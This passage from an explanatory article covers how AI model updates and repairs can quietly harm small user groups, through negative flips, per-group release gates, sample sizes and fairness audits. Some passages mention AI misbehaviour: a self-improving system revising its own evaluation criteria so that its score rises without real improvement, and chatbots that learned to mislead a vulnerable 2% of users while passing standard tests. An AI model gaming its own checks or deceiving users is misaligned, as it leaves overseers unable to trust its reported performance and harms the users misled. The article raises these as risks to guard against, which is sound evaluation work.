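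The team then goes through a task one step at a time, asking whether Abi would think of taking the step, know what to do, and be able to tell that it had worked. If the answer is "no" or "maybe" and the team traces the problem to one of the five traits, it records an inclusivity fault. Women report Abi's traits more often than men do, so repairing these faults should help women in particular, but nobody has to record a user's gender.

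In eight sessions the teams found 83 faults and fixed 47 of them. The most common type, with 27 cases, was AI output that Abi would struggle to interpret. The teams also inspected some of their own repairs. The irrigation team had added a blue rectangle to a graph to show that users could click there. In a later session it decided that Abi wouldn't understand what the rectangle was for, and replaced it with a picture of a tap.

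The 83 faults are the teams' predictions, so they don't measure how many real users would have trouble. The inspection also finds only the kinds of faults its questions cover. Until the last two sessions, no team considered that a user might not believe the AI. When the researchers added a question about this, the frost team found that its product gave growers who doubted the AI nothing to do next. To save time, all three teams used only Abi, so they may have missed faults that affect people like Tim.

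### The 69-person experiment

In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) tested the game team's repairs on 69 people who had never taken an AI course, most of them students at one university. The original screens were used by 34 people and the repaired ones by 35. Both groups watched two AI players, predicted the blue player's next moves and described how it made its choices.

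| Measure | Original | Repaired | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, everyone (average score) | 109 | 129 | 0.049, one-sided |
| Understanding, women (average score) | 99 | 128 | 0.015, one-sided |
| Error in predicting moves (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.089 |
| Women's median understanding score, points below men's | 44 | 24 | – |

A one-sided test can detect only improvement. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would give a p-value of about 0.10 for everyone's understanding, so the evidence of a general benefit is weak. The evidence for women is better. Anderson and colleagues also describe the narrowing of the gender gap as significant, but their test compared women with women and did not examine the gap itself.

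The repairs did not significantly change how well people predicted moves and may have made predictions worse, which a team that measured only understanding would have missed. One repair added a list of the five best squares from the blue player's previous move. The list was a good guide if the game continued as expected but misleading if the opponent had changed the situation. In one such case, 20 of the 34 people with the original screens chose the correct square, compared with 8 of the 35 with the repaired ones.

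### When the average rises and a group loses

A repair can also help most users and harm a minority group. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 90% to 93% for 9,000 users and lowers it from 80% to 70% for another 1,000. The average rises from 89% to 90.7%. If half of the smaller group then leaves, the average rises again, to 91.8%, although the service is no better for anyone.

Running both versions on the same cases shows where the losses are. A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. For a group *g*, the negative flip rate is

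$$\mathrm{NFR}_g = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right},\ \text{group } g)$$

The table gives one set of flips that would produce the success rates in the example, with one case per user.

| Group | Right before | Broken | Repaired | Right after | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 users | 8,100 | 162 | 432 | 8,370 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 users | 800 | 150 | 50 | 700 | 18.8% |
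| Everyone | 8,900 | 312 | 482 | 9,070 | 3.5% |

The overall rate of 3.5% looks harmless, so the operator has to calculate the rate for each group. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on negative flips, calculates the rate as a share of all cases instead of those the old version got right, which understates the damage to a group that was already badly served. If an update breaks 10 answers per 100 questions, a group that used to get 40 right answers loses a quarter of them, while a group that used to get 90 loses a ninth.

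*MUSCLE* (2024) measured negative flips in language model updates and found more when the overall gain was smaller. Rates exceeded 60% in some updates and were high for summaries, where even a slightly lower score can count as a flip.

### Predicting which answers an update will break

If an operator could predict negative flips, it could send the risky requests to the old version. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested possible warning signals on updates of small open models from four families (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*). The signals included the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same words. They scored each signal by how often it ranks a random flip above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5.

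On the main multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old model had answered correctly, but an operator handling live requests doesn't know which questions those are. Among all questions, it scored 0.59 to 0.63. Differences between the versions were more often useful for code and hard mathematics, but no signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely helped. Negative flips were also not simply the questions that were hard for the old model.

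Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of three trials, because the old model also missed some questions that the new one would have answered correctly. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and did not use a separate reasoning phase, so flips in larger current models may be easier to predict. The study compared types of task, not groups of users. For now, an operator who wants to know whether an update harms a group has to test it on that group.

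### Needless questions and missing ones

The support chatbot at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre, often asked users for details it didn't need. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) rewrote part of the chatbot's instructions and tested the new version on 288 questions from real traffic, using two language models. They also ran the unchanged chatbot a second time, because its answers vary by chance.

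| Model and outcome | Unchanged, first run | Unchanged, second run | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked a clarifying question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, failed to ask a necessary one | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6, asked a clarifying question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6, failed to ask a necessary one | 15 | 17 | 24 |

With Claude, the number of clarifying questions fell by 17 without any repair. Comparing the repaired chatbot with the first run would therefore overstate the repair's effect by more than half. The counts also include necessary questions, so not every question that disappeared was needless.

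When the user didn't name a computer, the chatbot should have asked which one they meant, but it answered anyway. The facility has more than one supercomputer, so the user may get instructions for the wrong one. Newcomers are probably the most likely to leave out the name and the least likely to notice the mistake, which would make them a quiet group. The repair may well be worth making, since helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by about four to one. But a test that counted only clarifying questions would have missed the harm. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues advise measuring the opposite error after every repair.

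### Repairing the reported fault

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined whether an AI system that is shown a failure repairs that failure in particular. The data came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. For the changes in the study, the system had picked one failed task at random and shown it to the model that proposed the change. If the failure guided the repair, the new agent should have solved that task more often than the other tasks its predecessor had failed.

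Across 145 changes, the new agents solved 8.3% of the tasks shown to the system and 11.6% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the failures guided the repairs. On one benchmark, a typical change repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The system prompted for general improvements and did not show the failed task to the agent that wrote the code, which may explain the result. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

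He then showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, the failed question and the correct answer before it revised its own instructions. The revised model correctly answered 52% of the questions it had been shown and 27% of its other earlier failures, so this time the failure shown did guide the repair. Yet overall accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. The revisions repaired 28% of the 37 failures but broke 31% of the 143 correct answers, often because the new answers were too long or in the wrong format.

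A second experiment also measured accuracy on held-out questions, which were not used to write or choose the repairs. Accuracy on these rose mainly when many failures shared one cause that the model could fix, such as a planted rule to round results to the nearest ten. He therefore recommends reporting three results for each repair: whether it fixed the failure shown, whether it fixed related failures, and how it changed accuracy on held-out cases. The second result matters especially for a quiet group, because each report from that group stands for many failures that nobody reported.

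### A release gate for each group

A release gate can catch these losses only if its test cases keep the same mix of user groups from one release to the next. A fresh sample of current users isn't enough, because badly served users may have left. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues fixed their set of questions before the experiment and merged duplicates, so a common question counted only once.

The operator runs both versions on these cases and requires, for every group,

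$$a_g^{\text{new}} \ge a_g^{\text{old}} - \delta \qquad\qquad o_g^{\text{new}} \le o_g^{\text{old}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_g$ is the group's success rate, $o_g$ is the rate of the opposite error (such as leaving out needed questions after a repair meant to stop needless ones), and $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are the largest losses the operator will accept. If $\delta$ is 3 percentage points, the update in the example fails because the smaller group loses 10 points. Unlike Keeta's combined score, this gate limits each measure separately.

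The test cases should contain the clues found in real conversations, since the chatbots that learned to mislead a vulnerable 2% of users did no worse on standard tests. Whoever writes the repairs should not see all of the cases, or the repairs may work only on those. A system that improves itself must also be unable to change the tests its repairs must pass. Pu and colleagues warn that if such a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in the test.

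Even a simple check before accepting a change can prevent some damage. In one of He's experiments, a small model rewrote its instructions and then got 14.0% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. When the system allowed up to three attempts and kept the first that did not lower the score on a separate set of questions, the share fell to 9.6%.

A limit on losses does little for a group that the old version already served badly. If the group's success rate stays at 40%, every update passes. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) builds a similar comparison into training, by minimising the largest increase in any group's loss over the previous model:

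$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{old}})\big]$$

This protects groups against getting worse, but it does not prioritize the group with the worst service. To do that, the operator needs a minimum success rate for every group or an objective such as worst-group loss.

### What 28 test cases can show

Testing each group separately takes many more cases. If a group has 28 cases, each additional failure lowers its success rate by 3.6 percentage points, so a limit of 3 points allows no net loss. The table shows how precision improves with more cases, assuming 20% of outcomes differ between versions.

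| Test cases in the group | Effect of one failure | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3.6 points | 17 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 8.8 points |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |

If the differences between the two versions are due to chance and favour neither one, a group with 28 cases will still show a net loss about 41% of the time. With seven such groups, a rule that blocks an update when any group shows a net loss would stop about 98% of harmless updates.

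The operator could instead block an update only when the loss is too large to be due to chance. But with 28 cases, this rule would detect the 10-point loss in the example less than a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 120 cases if both versions handle the same ones, or about 230 per version if they handle different ones. Until it has enough cases, the operator must either delay some good updates or release some harmful ones. Delay seems the better choice if a failure could do serious damage.

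Running the same 28 cases many times reduces random variation in the answers but still covers only 28 situations. The best remedy is usually oversampling, which means collecting extra cases from a small group. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random sample would need 20,000 cases to include 400 from that group, while sampling it directly takes 400. The operator can then give these cases less weight when calculating the overall average.

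Pooling takes less work but can hide the harm. A statistical model might treat the average change across all users as if it were 50 extra cases from the group. If the group's 28 real cases show an average loss of 10 points and the average across all users is a gain of 1.7, the pooled estimate is a loss of only 2.5 points, and the update passes. Pooling is safer between groups likely to have the same problems, such as speakers of two dialects that the system confuses in similar ways.

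### Unknown, private and overlapping groups

Operators often don't know who belongs to which group, and guessing makes losses look smaller. If 30% of the people a classifier assigns to the smaller group in the example actually belong to the larger one, the measured loss would be 6.1 points instead of 10. GenderMag partly avoids this problem by checking for faults linked to ways of using technology. Operators could also test by the language of a request, which is usually clear from the text.

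A more accurate method is to recruit volunteers who state their group and agree to take part in tests. The operator then doesn't need to know which groups its other users belong to. But results for a very small group can identify its members. Only five participants in the game experiment belonged to the LGBTQIA* community, too few for statistical tests, so Hamid and colleagues listed each one's gender category, traits and scores, without names. A company that published such a list about its customers could expose them. It could instead publish only whether each group passed, though outsiders would then have less to check.

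The number of groups grows quickly when characteristics combine. Seven regions, five languages and four age bands make 140 groups. If each group's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will set off seven alarms on average. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real losses in small groups even harder to detect. It seems sensible to apply the gate to a short list of groups chosen in advance and to treat alarms from the others as a reason to collect more cases.

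The operator can't shorten the list by assuming that updates always hurt the same groups. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) compared models with similar accuracy and measured how often their decisions about the same person differed. Decisions about disadvantaged people differed more often in two of the datasets, on credit and health, but less often in a third. The paper also found that optimising for fairness tends to change decisions in the smaller group, because each decision has more effect on that group's average. A developer could therefore pass a test on a small group by changing a few decisions without making the system better for the group.

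### Fairness audits across updates

Some audits measure whether an update has narrowed the gap between groups. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study audits that run the updated model and the original on the same cases. They conclude that an operator who claims a smaller gap needs a statistical method suited to how the cases were sampled, an explicit margin for the decision, and results for each group.

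Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, prove how many cases an auditor needs when a company plans to replace its model. They focus on statistical parity, measured here as the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. The auditor sees a sample of the old model's decisions and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible replacements, and has to find a replacement with the same gap. For a finite set, a sufficient number of cases is of the order of

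$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8\,|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$, in this formula, is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For 1,000 possible replacements, an error of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this gives about 86,000 cases. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number. The formula covers the worst case, and the method often needs far fewer. In experiments with 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data about reoffending and by 0.8 points on data about school performance.

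For infinite sets of models, the sufficient number of cases also grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$, where $\alpha$ is one group's share of the sample. If that share is 2%, the auditor needs about 13 times as many cases as with an even split, which is another reason to oversample. No finite number of cases is enough if the possible replacements can produce any pattern of decisions on samples of any size, but this limit is mainly theoretical because real models have a limited number of parameters.

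The guarantee covers only the property that the auditor tests, and statistical parity doesn't depend on whether decisions are correct. Suppose a lender approves half of the applicants in each group, both before and after an update. In the larger group the same people get loans, but in the smaller one the new model refuses many reliable borrowers and approves others who can't repay. The gap in approval rates is zero both times, so the update passes the audit, although a count of negative flips would have revealed the harm.
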